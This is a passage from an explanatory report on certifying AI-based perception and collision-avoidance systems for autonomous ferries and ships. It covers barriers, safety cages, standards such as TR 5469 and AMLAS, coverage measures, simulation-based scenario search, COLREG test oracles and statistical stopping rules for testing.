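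An assessor also cannot test a model's safeguards one at a time, as is usually possible with ordinary software checks, because retraining the model against one hazard can affect how it handles the others.

Markussen and colleagues see AI as less of a change from earlier software. They point out that conventional software cannot be tested exhaustively either, and they expect AI to aggravate existing problems more often than it creates new ones. They are right about testing, but the missing specification is a larger change than they allow. They also worry that some AI systems give different results for the same input. This is a minor concern for a boat detector with fixed weights, which normally returns the same boxes for the same picture. Its output for a slightly different picture is harder to predict.

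TR 5469 classifies AI by usage level and technology class. The usage level describes how closely the AI is involved in a safety function, from A1, where it can make automated decisions inside the safety system, to D, where designers have separated it so that it cannot affect safety. The technology class describes whether existing methods are enough to make the AI safe. Developers can apply existing standards to Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and nobody yet knows an adequate set of methods for Class III. One product can contain several classes. For example, the code libraries beneath a neural network may be Class I while the trained model is Class II or III.

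A detector that steers an uncrewed ferry away from boats would be at level A1 if the ferry's designers counted collision avoidance as a safety function. The detector's class depends on whether additional methods can reduce the risk enough, which the surveyor has to find out.

### DNV's study for the petroleum regulator

The regulator, Havtil, commissioned the DNV study to find out how AI might contribute to major accidents such as fires, explosions and oil leaks. Markussen and colleagues reviewed literature, regulations and standards but did not test any products, so the study is evidence of how experienced assessors reason about AI, not of how well AI works offshore.

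They do not expect AI in dedicated safety functions soon, because these functions have fairly simple logic offshore and the added complexity of a trained model would be hard to justify. In the longer term, a model might serve as an extra trigger for a shutdown that only a person can start today. They expect AI much sooner in systems for control, advice, planning and condition monitoring, which have less strict requirements but can also contribute to an accident.

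Their most detailed example is predictive maintenance on a drilling platform. Sensors record vibration, temperature and pressure, and a model trained on past failures and maintenance reports suggests when to service each machine. If the model also sets the interval between services, a wrong prediction can leave a worn part in use.

The study adds that companies might use such advice to justify testing safety equipment less often. This could lower the integrity of a safety function even though the advisory model is not part of it. Suppose a shutdown valve has a 1.8% chance each year of developing a dangerous hidden fault. If it is tested every year, a fault stays hidden for six months on average, so the valve fails on about 0.9% of demands, which is within SIL 2. If it is tested every two years, it fails on about 1.8% of demands, which is only SIL 1.

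Other applications include planning, energy use, monitoring compliance with safety rules, automated drilling, and control of valves and pumps. Underwater inspection vehicles would probably be the first to become fully autonomous, because their collisions usually do little damage.

Havtil's rules are based on barriers, which are measures that stop a fault from becoming an accident or limit the harm. A single failure must not have unacceptable consequences, however carefully the company built the system that failed. Markussen and colleagues conclude that a company must make an AI model as robust as possible and still have independent barriers around it.

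A barrier only works if something triggers it in time. A model in a situation it was not trained for may give a wrong output without an alarm, so the barrier has to detect the danger without relying on that model or its software. A manual override that runs on the same hardware as the model does not count as independent. According to the study, detection will probably be the main obstacle to safe use of AI in many cases, particularly where detection depends on people, and deep knowledge of the process is more valuable to an operator than knowledge of how the algorithm works.

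The need for barriers also affects technology qualification. Havtil's guidelines refer to DNV-RP-A203, DNV's general method for new technology, but Markussen and colleagues write that it focuses on physical components and gives limited guidance on software. They add that qualifying the model alone may not be enough. If an AI controller makes it harder for an operator to notice danger, the company may have to replace a manual shutdown with an automatic one, with new sensors and more advanced logic.

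### How much a person can count for

Havtil requires companies to set their own risk acceptance criteria, which limit how often accidents of a given severity may happen. Shared technical standards keep the results similar for ordinary equipment. The petroleum industry had no such standard or guideline for AI when DNV wrote the study, so two companies could reach different decisions about the same model.

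The standards restrict what a company may assume in its calculations. If a control function was not developed to a SIL, the company must assume that the function will have a dangerous undetected fault more often than once in ten years. The company may assume at most a tenfold reduction in risk from a barrier that a person has to activate.

Suppose a company accepts one fatal accident in 20,000 years from a crane with an AI controller. It can assume at best one dangerous fault in ten years from the controller, and that an operator with a stop button will stop nine in ten of these, which leaves one in 100 years. Other barriers, such as an automatic stop at SIL 2 or a rule that keeps people away from the load, have to reduce the risk by the remaining factor of 200.

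Classification societies could apply the same ceiling to a person supervising a ferry. If the detector misses one kayak in 100 and the supervisor catches 90% of those misses, together they still miss one in 1,000, which is twice the ferry's limit. Even that rate assumes the supervisor can see the kayak by some means other than the detector's display.

### Putting conventional limits around a model

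Markussen and colleagues describe four ways in which industries manage the risk of software failure. The last column applies them to a ferry's lookout.

| Strategy | Example from industry | On a ferry |
|---|---|---|
| Independent control function | A second means of holding a drilling rig in position | A person takes over the steering |
| Independent safety function | A pressure sensor that shuts down a plant | A separate sensor that triggers an emergency stop |
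| Operational restriction | Keeping people out of a danger zone | Lower speed, or crossings in daylight only |
| Control function of high integrity | Critical controls in aircraft, trains and cars | Proof that the perception system itself misses few enough boats |

The petroleum and maritime industries mostly combine the first three. According to the study, this is far easier in many cases than showing that an AI system is safe by itself. In the usual design, a trained model may choose any action within limits that a simpler, conventional function enforces. For instance, a model might adjust a valve to increase production, while an independent sensor shuts the plant down if the pressure passes a fixed limit. Designers do not have to understand every decision the model makes if pressure and a few similar measurements are enough to tell whether the plant is safe.

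TR 5469 calls one version of this design a safety cage. It warns that very tight limits remove the benefit of the model, because the system then behaves much like the limiter. The limits also have to allow for momentum, since a moving machine cannot stop instantly when it reaches a limit.

A safety cage suits some of a ferry's tasks well. If the ferry slows by at most 0.25 metres per second every second, the highest speed from which it can stop within a distance d is

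v = √(2 × 0.25 × d)

At 8 metres from the quay, this limit is 2 metres per second. A conventional program could calculate the limit from the ferry's position and the chart, and brake whenever the ferry exceeded it. The same approach works for charted shallows and the edge of the approved route, because an independent instrument can measure how close the ferry is to each.

### No gauge for empty water

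No comparably simple instrument can confirm that the water ahead is empty. Radar and lidar measure reflections, and someone has to decide which come from boats and which from waves, rain or birds.

A last-resort stop can be simpler than the main perception system because it doesn't need to classify the kayak or keep the ferry 20 metres away from it. If braking starts within one second, the ferry travels 2.5 metres before braking and 12.5 metres while stopping. The kayak travels 16.5 metres in the same 11 seconds. With 2.5 metres added for measurement error, the stop needs a range of 34 metres instead of 70. The lidar in the sea trials described earlier was reliable up to 50 metres, so a rule such as "stop if anything rises above the water within 34 metres" is worth trying on a slow ferry.

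The emergency-stop function would still have serious weaknesses. If the lidar checks the water ten times a second and mistakes a wave for an obstacle once in a million checks, the ferry makes an unnecessary emergency stop about every 28 hours of sailing. Raising the threshold would reduce those stops, but the lidar could then miss a kayak, which is not much higher than a wave. The crew would also have to switch the function off near the quay because the quay would trigger it, even though people are likely to be paddling there. The lidar's range of 34 metres would be far too short for a cargo ship that needs a kilometre to stop.

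The same weather can also impair both sensors. Suppose the camera misses 1% of kayaks and the lidar misses 5%. If the misses were independent, both would miss one kayak in 2,000, exactly the ferry's limit. But suppose 2% of encounters happen in heavy rain, when the camera misses 30% and the lidar 50%. Rain alone causes a joint miss rate of 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.3%, or one kayak in 333. Multiplying the two average miss rates would understate this risk by a factor of six.

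A second trained detector has the same weakness. TR 5469 recommends making redundant models differ in their training data, labelling rules, development teams and sensors. This should help with mistakes peculiar to one model, but rain can still make both models miss the same kayak. A surveyor should ask how often both detectors miss the same object in each condition before giving credit for the second.

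Stopping the ferry may not be safe either. Markussen and colleagues note that completely shutting down a rig's positioning system can itself be dangerous, and a ferry stopped in a shipping lane presents a similar problem. Lower speed is a more dependable barrier because it gives everyone more time to react, whatever the sensors miss. Assessors still need evidence about the detector itself, so an automatic lookout remains partly in the fourth row of the table, with the controls of aircraft and cars.

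### Data, coverage and acceptance in other industries

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024, covering systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Its central idea, learning assurance, replaces the usual path from requirement to code with checks on data, training and the finished model. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on turning its approach into formal guidance. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are preparing a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324.

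In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and AI in road vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a provisional document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. ISO's draft covers AI in vehicles starting with how to apply ISO 26262, the car industry's adaptation of IEC 61508. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, reached its third edition in 2023. It is built around a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety.

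| Document | Data | Coverage | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper | Complete and representative; separate data for the final test | The operational design domain | Performance targets that the applicant justifies |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements for datasets throughout their life | Conditions relevant to the vehicle's safety requirements | An assurance argument tied to those requirements |
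| UL 4600 | Evidence within the safety case | Long lists of hazards and conditions to consider | An independently assessed safety case |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Data linked to each identified risk | Variations of each dangerous situation | Criteria that fit a general principle of tolerable risk |

None of them contains a miss rate that could be used for a ship's detector. They are more useful for identifying what a supplier has to justify. TR 5469, for example, has four criteria for data. For kayaks, the supplier would have to show that its data includes every dangerous situation in the hazard analysis, such as a kayak in low sun, and that the test data covers reasonable variations of each situation. The dataset would also have to be large and diverse enough, and the detector's results would have to stay stable under changes that a person would consider unimportant, such as a slightly different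 paddle.

TR 5469 lets the developer choose the acceptance criteria and then show, for instance in an assurance case, that they agree with an established principle. One such principle is that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Another, from French railways, is that a new system must be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. The French principle is close to shipping's equivalence principle and raises the same problem of measuring how well the old system performs, in this case the human lookout.

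ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is informative, so a supplier cannot formally comply with it. BSI, the British standards body, still listed it as current in August 2026. Its planned successor, the TS 22440 series, will contain requirements. DIN's German project page, *Artificial intelligence*, says these cover the use of conventional functions to keep an AI system safe, and BSI describes material in the series specific to machine learning. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

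### The York method and a TÜV catalogue

The University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) in 2021. It gives developers a procedure to follow rather than a list of requirements. Markussen and colleagues recommend using it to gather evidence about a component during development.

AMLAS has six stages: the component's scope, its safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and a pattern for the matching part of the safety case. For the ferry, the scope stage would record that the perception system must report kayaks before they come within 70 metres. The second stage would turn this into limits on missed kayaks and position error in each condition, and those limits would determine which pictures to collect in the data stage. The verification stage uses data that the developers have not seen.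 AMLAS fits well with DNV's contracts because a contract's guarantee can serve as the starting requirement. It too leaves the size of the limits to the people responsible for the whole system.

The TÜV organisations are technical inspection bodies with roots in Germany and Austria. One of them, TÜV Austria, worked with the Johannes Kepler University in Linz on *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which sets out a public certification process and audit catalogue. (Markussen and colleagues attribute it to TÜV in Germany.) Auditors examine software development, functional requirements, data quality, data protection and ethics. The catalogue covers only low-risk applications, and *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* describes certification of high-risk ones, such as fully autonomous robots working among people, as some time away. An automatic lookout would probably be outside the catalogue's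 scope, so a certificate under this scheme would not be a reason to trust one, though a classification society could borrow the questions about data.

### What a classification society could adopt

Several of these practices would work for a single ship. A classification society could require conventional limits on speed, depth and distance from the quay, give no credit for an override that shares hardware with the model, and cap the credit for a human supervisor at a factor of ten. It could also adopt the four data criteria and the AMLAS stages, because neither depends on how many ships carry the equipment.

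High-integrity development is harder to transfer to shipping. Markussen and colleagues point out that suppliers of critical controls for aircraft, cars and trains often depend on spreading the development cost over many identical systems. If the extra work on a detector cost €20 million, it would add €10 to each of two million cars but €1 million to each of 20 ferries. Using the same perception product on many ships would reduce the cost per ship.

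Aviation also benefits from more centralised regulation. EASA approves aircraft designs for the whole European Union, so its interpretation of "representative data" applies to every manufacturer seeking its approval. In shipping, each flag state can interpret the term for itself, and shipowners can choose between classification societies.

The petroleum industry is closer to shipping. Havtil mostly prescribes results rather than technical solutions, and a company that departs from the recommended standards must show that its own solution is at least as good. Most companies follow the standards to avoid that work, and Markussen and colleagues want the industry to write joint guidelines for AI that work the same way. IACS could write such guidelines for ship perception, with a common test and definition of a missed vessel. If only one classification society introduced a strict test, a manufacturer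 whose detector failed it could apply to another.

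## Choosing test situations and deciding when to stop

A common test for ship perception would require agreement on which situations to include and when testing may stop. Both are hard to settle because the number of possible situations has no practical limit. Engineers discuss this problem in terms of coverage, meaning how well a set of tests represents the situations, inputs or faults that matter. But people use the word for at least four measurements, and a high figure for one is weak evidence that the others are high.

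### Four measurements called coverage

| Coverage of | What the tester counts | What a high figure shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Parts of the program that the tests run | Little of the program is completely untested | Whether the trained model recognises boats |
| Neurons | Units of the network that the test pictures activate | The pictures cause varied activity in the network | Whether the outputs are right |
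| Input conditions | Combinations of light, weather, type of craft and so on | The tester has not forgotten a listed condition | Conditions nobody listed, and how often the detector fails in each |
| Scenarios | Arrangements of vessels, courses, speeds and surroundings | The ship has met many kinds of traffic | Situations outside the chosen ranges, and how common each one is |

Since code coverage is nearly useless for a trained model, researchers proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate. A neuron is a small calculating unit, and it counts as activated when its output exceeds a chosen threshold. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei and colleagues found that ten random inputs ran all the code of each network they examined but activated at most about a third of its neurons. Neuron coverage is therefore harder to achieve than code coverage,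 but that does not make it a better guide to faults.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) tested whether inputs designed to raise neuron coverage would expose more faults. The resulting test sets exposed fewer faults, their inputs looked less natural, and the networks' answers were skewed towards particular classes. None of these networks was a boat detector, but a surveyor still has good reason to reject neuron coverage as evidence that a detector finds kayaks.

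Coverage of conditions and scenarios is more useful, because a surveyor can compare the list of those tested with the ship's operational design domain. Testing every condition does not ensure that every scenario is tested. For example, a supplier's pictures may show kayaks in all the lighting conditions in which the ferry may operate, while none of its scenarios has a kayak emerging from behind a moored ship just as the ferry turns to avoid another vessel.

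### What 25 tests find and what they miss

Suppose a tester varies six conditions (light, type of craft, hull colour, visibility, waves and direction of approach) and gives each one five values. That makes 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. At ten arranged encounters a day, trying each combination once would take more than four years.

Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests by covering every combination of values within each small group of conditions, rather than across all six conditions at once. In its most common form, every value of one condition has to appear with every value of each other condition in at least one test. Six conditions form 15 pairs, and with five values each, every pair has 25 combinations, which makes 375 in total. One test covers 15 of these, one for each pair, so the tester needs at least 375/15 = 25 tests.

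Twenty-five are also enough. The tester numbers the values of each condition from 0 to 4 and runs through all 25 combinations of light (a) and type of craft (b). The other four conditions follow from those two:

hull colour = a + b, visibility = a + 2b, waves = a + 3b, direction = a + 4b

In each case the tester keeps only the remainder after dividing by 5. Every pair of values then occurs exactly once. (Some combinations may be physically impossible, such as low sun in thick fog, and replacing them can add a few tests.)

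The 25 tests can miss faults that need three conditions at once. If low sun is value 4 for light and a kayak is value 2 for craft, the hull colour in the only test with a kayak in low sun is 4 + 2 = 6, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Suppose value 1 is white. A detector that misses only dark kayaks in low sun will then pass all 25 tests, because none of them includes a dark kayak in low sun. The tests contain 500 of the 2,500 possible combinations of three values, so a fault of this kind has an 80% chance of going undetected.

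Covering every combination of three values takes 125 tests, and every combination of four takes 625. Testing pairs works well for ordinary software when one or two conditions trigger most faults. There is less reason to expect this of a trained detector, because its misses may depend on light, colour, distance and background together.

One test per combination is also very little evidence. If the detector misses 30% of white kayaks in low sun, it still has a 70% chance of passing that test. Showing that the miss rate is no higher than about 5% takes 60 encounters without a miss, or 1,500 for all 25 combinations. A sensible tester would use the first 25 tests to look for weak spots and then run most of the remaining encounters on those.

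### Fifty-five standard encounters

Developers of collision avoidance systems have often tested far less than this. *On the Verification and Validation of AI Navigation Algorithms* (Porres, Azimi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 132 papers from 2010 to 2020. In 86 of them, researchers tested their algorithm in 1 to 12 simulated scenarios. In three, they used a real or model boat. The rest reported no verification or validation.

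DNV has published a larger starting set. *Generating Structured Set of Encounters for Verifying Automated Collision and Grounding Avoidance* (Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues, 2023) describes 55 situations, each with one, two or three other ships. The situations come from past traffic, interviews with experienced navigators and an analysis of how the COLREG rules interact. If a system fails any situation in this screening set, the supplier has to correct the software and start the set again.

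In 1987, the Japanese researcher Imazu proposed a set of 22 test situations. Their positions and speeds are fixed, although a small change in either can completely alter how a system behaves. In the situations with several ships, all the ships reach the same point at the same moment, which is unlikely at sea. DNV's free software, Ship Traffic Generator, can produce any number of variations and spread the encounters out in time.

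The software works backwards from the planned meeting to find where the other ship should start. Suppose the ship under test sails north at 10 knots and should meet another ship head-on in 12 minutes. In that time it will cover 2 nautical miles, and the other ship, at 8 knots, will cover 1.6. The software therefore places the other ship 3.6 nautical miles ahead, heading south. The user can then vary the speeds, bearings and timing, or add shallow water that limits where the ship can turn.

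Variations matter most near the boundaries between rules. In DNV's default settings, the tolerance for a head-on meeting is 5 degrees. Both ships must give way in a head-on meeting, but only one must in a crossing, so a difference of one degree can change what the rules require. Testing only at 0 and 45 degrees would not show how the system behaves at 4, 5 and 6 degrees.

### DNV's test loop

A tester cannot work out in advance where such boundaries will cause trouble. Pedersen and colleagues (2023) point out that a system may easily handle a situation that troubles human navigators and fail in one that they find simple. DNV's answer is to let the results of earlier tests determine the next ones. Pedersen, Glomsrud and colleagues (2020), in *Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems*, presented a prototype that they developed in cooperation with FFI, Norway's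 defence research establishment. It runs as a loop:

1. A scenario manager generates a situation from data on the ship, weather and sea. It sets the position, course and speed of every other vessel.
2. A simulator runs the situation. It combines a digital twin of the ship, including its sensors and machinery, with a virtual world of charts, weather and traffic. The navigation software under test steers the simulated ship.
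3. An evaluation program scores the result for safety and compliance with COLREG, and possibly for efficiency.
4. A search program uses the scores to choose new situations close to those in which the system did badly, and the loop starts again.

Suppose the ship passes another vessel at 400 metres in most crossings but at only 90 metres when the other vessel approaches from 70 degrees at 18 knots. The search program would next try 68 and 72 degrees, and 17 and 19 knots. If the passing distance falls to 20 metres at 72 degrees, the program tries larger angles. In a fixed grid of tests, most runs would cover crossings that the ship handles well.

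Porres and colleagues built a similar search around a neural network that predicts which scenarios will be challenging. The network trains on each new simulation result. They tried the search with 6,000 scenarios on a collision avoidance system that was itself a trained network, and report that most of the scenarios it selected were challenging. The search is therefore an efficient way to find problems, but the number of failures depends on how good the search is as well as on the ship.

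The behaviour of the other ships limits what any such loop can find. Tengesdal and Johansen, in *Simulation Framework and Software Environment for Evaluating Automatic Ship Collision Avoidance Algorithms*, criticise several earlier test suites, including one built on DNV's CyberSea simulator, because the other vessels keep a constant speed or velocity. Real officers turn and slow down when worried. Their own simulator lets the user give any vessel its own collision avoidance system, or have it follow its route without reacting to other traffic.

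Classification societies want to use these tools in approval. DNV's *Proving the case for simulation-based testing* describes SEAOPS, a fishing-vessel project in which DNV set out to develop an automatic, large-scale testing tool for its class and certification services. MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, has scored two collision avoidance systems on safety, COLREG compliance and operational performance, and plans to turn its testbed into a framework for certification bodies.

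### Deciding whether a ship acted in "ample time"

The third step of the loop needs a test oracle to decide whether the ship passed. A collision is easy to recognise, but compliance with COLREG is harder to judge because the rules require action in "ample time", "readily apparent" changes of course, and "good seamanship". Vasanthan and colleagues explain that the drafters made the rules flexible so that they would fit many situations.

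Suppose two cargo ships are 4 nautical miles apart and closing at 20 knots, so they will meet in 12 minutes. The ship that must give way turns after 7 minutes, with 5 left. An oracle that requires 6 minutes' notice fails this manoeuvre, and one that requires 4 passes it. Neither number is in COLREG. A limit in minutes is also unsuitable for the small ferry in the earlier example, which reports a kayak at 70 metres and closes at 4 metres per second. The ferry has only 17.5 seconds to act, so it would fail every time.

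The limit therefore has to depend on the size, speed and manoeuvrability of the vessels and on the room available. Vasanthan and colleagues describe two ways to make the rules testable. One uses formulas that give penalties and scores for each encounter with a single ship, and the other translates the rules into formal logic. They consider vague terms still difficult to translate, and having several ships makes this harder. COLREG describes encounters between two vessels, but a ship that meets several may have to keep its course for one and turn for another. Slides by Frey, Kargén and Varró (2025), *Assessing Scene Generation Techniques for Testing COLREGS-Compliance of Autonomous Surface Vehicles*, list ambiguity in multi-ship encounters among the difficulties.

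Even a fairly accurate oracle can mislead when failures are rare. Suppose 50 of 10,000 simulated encounters are real violations. The oracle catches 90% of them, or 45, and wrongly fails 1% of the other 9,950, or about 100. Fewer than a third of the reported failures are real. A search program makes this worse because it concentrates on low-scoring encounters and may spend hours exploring ones the oracle scored wrongly. The five violations the oracle missed are more dangerous, because nothing directs the search back to them.

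### Scoring the rules and predicting untested encounters

A pass or fail result also does little to guide the search, because it does not show how close the ship came to failing. In *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (2022), Torben and colleagues use a score instead. They write each requirement in Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time, such as "the distance is always at least 50 metres" or "the course changes by 30 degrees within 60 seconds".

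The score, called robustness, is the margin by which the ship meets or misses the requirement. For "always at least 50 metres", it is the smallest distance during the run minus 50. A ship that gets no closer than 62 metres scores +12, and one that gets as close as 45 metres scores −5. When a ship has to meet two requirements, the lower score counts. The tester has to put the two scores on a common scale first, because a shortfall of 5 metres and a shortfall of 5 degrees would otherwise be treated as equally serious.

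A Gaussian process then estimates the scores of encounters that nobody has simulated. It is a statistical model which assumes that similar encounters have similar scores, and it gives each prediction a standard deviation that grows with distance from the nearest tests. The search picks encounters where the predicted score is low or the uncertainty is high. One simple way to combine the two is to subtract two standard deviations from the prediction:

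| Untested crossing | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other ship at 40 degrees | +30 | 5 | +20 |
| Other ship at 70 degrees | +25 | 20 | −15 |

The search would simulate the crossing at 70 degrees next. The model predicts that the ship will pass, but there are too few results near that angle to rule out a failure. Each new result reduces the uncertainty about similar encounters. Testing ends when the search finds a real violation, or when the cautious estimate is above zero for every encounter in the chosen range.

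This is a stopping rule, which most test methods lack. Torben and colleagues tried the method on the collision avoidance system of a small high-speed vessel. They report that the method could complete a verification in feasible time and found violations that would have been difficult to find by hand or by brute force.

The model's confidence is only as reliable as the assumption that scores change smoothly between situations. When the applicable rule changes from head-on to crossing, the ship's manoeuvre can change abruptly, and so can its score. The ship could fail in a narrow band between 5 and 6 degrees but pass on either side, and the model would predict a pass in that band with high confidence. A surveyor should ask for extra tests along every boundary where the applicable rule changes, whatever the model predicts.

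Tengesdal and Johansen note that the method leaves out fixed obstacles and uncertainty about the other ships' positions, and that Torben and colleagues do not discuss how it scales to more complex scenarios. Scaling is a serious concern because ten values for each of two quantities give 100 combinations, while six quantities give a million. With a Gaussian process, testers do not need to try every combination, but the number of combinations that could contain a fault still grows just as fast.

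### Making the scenario itself go wrong

Choosing only the starting positions leaves out later events, such as a radar losing a boat for ten seconds or the other ship turning unexpectedly. *Validation of marine collision avoidance systems using Adaptive Stress Testing*, a study from NTNU, notes that earlier marine methods identify challenging scenarios but do not address how a scenario unfolds in simulation.

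Adaptive stress testing treats the disturbances as moves by an opponent. At each step of the simulation, a search program chooses a disturbance, such as an error in the other ship's reported position, and tries to cause a collision. To stop it from choosing absurd disturbances, the tester gives it a reward for likely ones. It looks for the sequence x₁ to x_T that ends in a failure and has the highest value of

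log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_T)

where p is the probability of each disturbance according to the tester's model. The program usually learns by reinforcement learning or a tree search, repeating the encounter many times and keeping what worked.

Suppose position errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 metres, and the search finds two ways to cause a collision within ten steps. The first needs one 56-metre error and no error in the other nine steps. The second needs a 16-metre error in the same direction at every step. The second is about 90 times more likely under the model, so the search selects it. An engineer learns that the ship is vulnerable to modest, persistent errors and can work on the tracker.

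Engineers first developed the method for safety-critical systems in aircraft and cars. Vasanthan and colleagues cite Vatle and colleagues (2024) for bringing it into maritime testing. It finds plausible sequences of unlucky events that would make the ship fail, and does so faster than random testing.

The method's answer depends heavily on the disturbance model. The calculation above treats the ten errors as independent. If a slightly misaligned camera pushes all ten in the same direction, the sequence is far more likely than calculated. The method also returns individual sequences, and the probability of the most likely one is not the total probability of a collision, because thousands of other sequences may also end in one.

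### Testing perception without the right answers

For a detector, the oracle problem is that someone has to label what is in each picture, and labels are expensive and sometimes wrong. Metamorphic testing avoids the need for labels by checking a relation between two outputs. For example, the number of boats a detector finds in a picture should stay the same when the picture is tilted by 3 degrees. If the number changes, at least one of the two answers is wrong.

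In *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software*, Yousaf, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) worked with DNV, where one of them is employed, to apply this idea to software for robots that collect rubbish from the seabed and must not damage plants. Vision-language models link pictures and text, so a robot's developers can ask for all visible rubbish without training a special detector. The researchers tested two freely available models. BLIP counts the items in each of four classes (animals, vegetation, objects and trash), and CLIP gives each class a confidence score.

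The researchers started from 30 underwater pictures that BLIP had classified correctly and allowed six changes: rotation by up to 5 degrees, scaling by up to 30%, a contrast adjustment, a slight loss of resolution, a small shear and a sideways shift of up to 3%. A genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate solutions over many rounds, searched for the smallest changes that altered the output most. They ran it ten times and compared it with random choices.

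| Result | BLIP | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures on which the guided search did better | 11 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Pictures on which random search did better | 7 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Output altered by one change, guided search | 92.8% | 73.3% |
| Output altered by one change, random search | 37.8% | 42.9% |

For BLIP, an altered output means that at least one count changed. For CLIP, the table counts an output as altered if the confidence for any class shifted by one percentage point, the most sensitive threshold. At a threshold of five points, no single change altered the output, and all six together did so in only 1.6% of random trials. The table's figures for CLIP overstate the practical effect, because a shift of one point would rarely change what a robot does.

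The figures for BLIP are more worrying. When the guided search combined two changes and the count changed, it differed by 8.4 objects on average. Scaling alone accounted for 38% of the violations the search found. But the assumption that the count should stay the same is also least secure for scaling. Enlarging a picture by 30% and cropping it to its original size removes about 41% of the scene, which may include a fish near the edge. Before counting such cases as failures, an assessor should check that the objects are still in the picture.

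Yousaf and colleagues conclude that BLIP is less reliable than CLIP in this setting, but the evidence for that ranking is weak because they measured the two models in different ways. They acknowledge that results may differ for other models and pictures, and that choosing only pictures without errors may have biased the test. Their broader finding, that small changes to a picture can disrupt these models, is well supported.

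Testers could run the same kind of test on a ship's detector, using spray, glare and slight rolling instead of underwater distortions. This would reveal unstable detections with little effort, but not a kayak that the detector misses in both the original and the altered picture, because the two results would match. To catch that error, the tester still needs to know that the kayak was there.

### The long tail and the point at which to stop

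Of these methods, only the Gaussian process has a rule for when to stop testing, and that rule covers only the encounters in the chosen range. Pedersen and colleagues (2023) describe the situations a ship may meet as a long-tailed distribution. The ship will meet most of the common situations, at the head, within months or a few years, but the rarer ones in the tail may occur only after 10, 100 or 1,000 years. Sea trials and a pilot period cover the common situations, and simulation is meant to reach much further along the tail. Vasanthan and colleagues add that at some point along the curve one may assume that the remaining risk is acceptable and put the ship into service.

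The picture shows clearly why sea trials are insufficient, but not where the acceptable point is. According to Pedersen and colleagues (2023), that point depends on the consequences of a failure, so a tester has to know both how often the remaining failures will occur and how bad they would be.

Situations that are each rare can together pose a large risk, so it would be a mistake to stop testing once every untested situation is individually rare. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of untested situation, and each occurs once in 1,000 years. The ferry then meets one of them every year on average. If one in ten of these encounters ends in a collision, the ferry has a collision every ten years on average, which is ten times the limit of one in a hundred years used earlier.

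Searching for failures does not show how often they would happen in service. Suppose a search runs 5,000 scenarios and finds 40 failures, a rate of 0.8%. This rate depends on the search as much as on the ship, because the search chose scenarios that were likely to fail. All 40 failures might need a combination of traffic that occurs once in a century. Another system with only one known failure would be far more dangerous if it failed whenever a fishing boat stopped ahead of the ship, which could happen every week.

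A search that finds no failures is also ambiguous. The system may be safe, the search may be poor, or the failures may lie outside the ranges the tester allowed. A tester could check the search by planting known faults in a copy of the software and counting how many it finds. Finding 19 of 20 would be some evidence that the search is effective, provided the planted faults resemble real ones.

To estimate a frequency, the tester has to draw scenarios at random according to the operational profile, or correct for having done otherwise. *Functional Safety Verification for Autonomous UGVs* takes the statistical route for an unmanned ground vehicle driving off-road, and reports that performance data from simulation could accurately predict overall performance. At sea, the correction could work as follows. Suppose kayaks in low sun make up 1% of real encounters, but the tester makes them 500 out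 of 1,000 simulations because they are difficult. Each of those runs then counts for only 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of an ordinary one. If the ship fails in 50 of them and in none of the other 500, the estimated failure rate is

50 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.1%

The other 500 runs covered ordinary encounters and produced no failures, which puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate for such encounters at 0.6%. Because ordinary encounters make up 99% of real use, the uncertainty about them is several times larger than the estimated contribution of the hard ones to the overall failure rate. A search that concentrates on difficult cases leaves this uncertainty in place. The correction also works only if the tester knows how likely each scenario was to be chosen, which is often hard to work out when a program picks each test based on the result of the last.

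Some situations will be missing from the profile. The Good-Turing estimate, a standard statistical tool, gives an idea of how often they will occur. Suppose the operator records 2,000 encounters on the route and sorts them into kinds, and 30 kinds occur exactly once. The chance that the next encounter is of an unrecorded kind is then about 30/2,000, or 1.5%. At ten encounters a day, the ferry would meet a new kind roughly once a week. The estimate depends on how finely the operator divides the kinds and on traffic staying much the same, but it is better than assuming that the profile is complete.

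To justify stopping, testers need a tolerable failure rate, based on the consequences of failure, and an upper limit on the actual rate, estimated from randomly drawn scenarios. They also need to allow for situations missing from the profile, for example with a rule that the ship slows down when it meets something unfamiliar. The supplier should first search for failures and correct them, then freeze the software and test it on a fresh random sample. Scenarios from the search cannot count towards that sample, because the supplier has already adjusted the software to pass them.

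Simulation can shorten the final sample. If each simulated encounter takes ten seconds, the 6,000 encounters without a miss needed for the ferry's limit of one miss in 2,000 take 17 hours instead of nearly two years. The resulting limit applies to simulated encounters, and a surveyor needs separate evidence that the simulator resembles the sea closely enough before applying it to the ship.

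## Simulators, sea trials and the human tester

A simulator is accurate enough if its errors are too small to change the decision that depends on its results. Those results can therefore be good evidence for one claim and useless for another. If a simulated ferry stops in 12.5 metres and the real one needs 13, the difference hardly matters when the ferry has to stay 20 metres from a kayak, but it could matter a lot when docking.

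### Ship motion, sensor output and camera pictures

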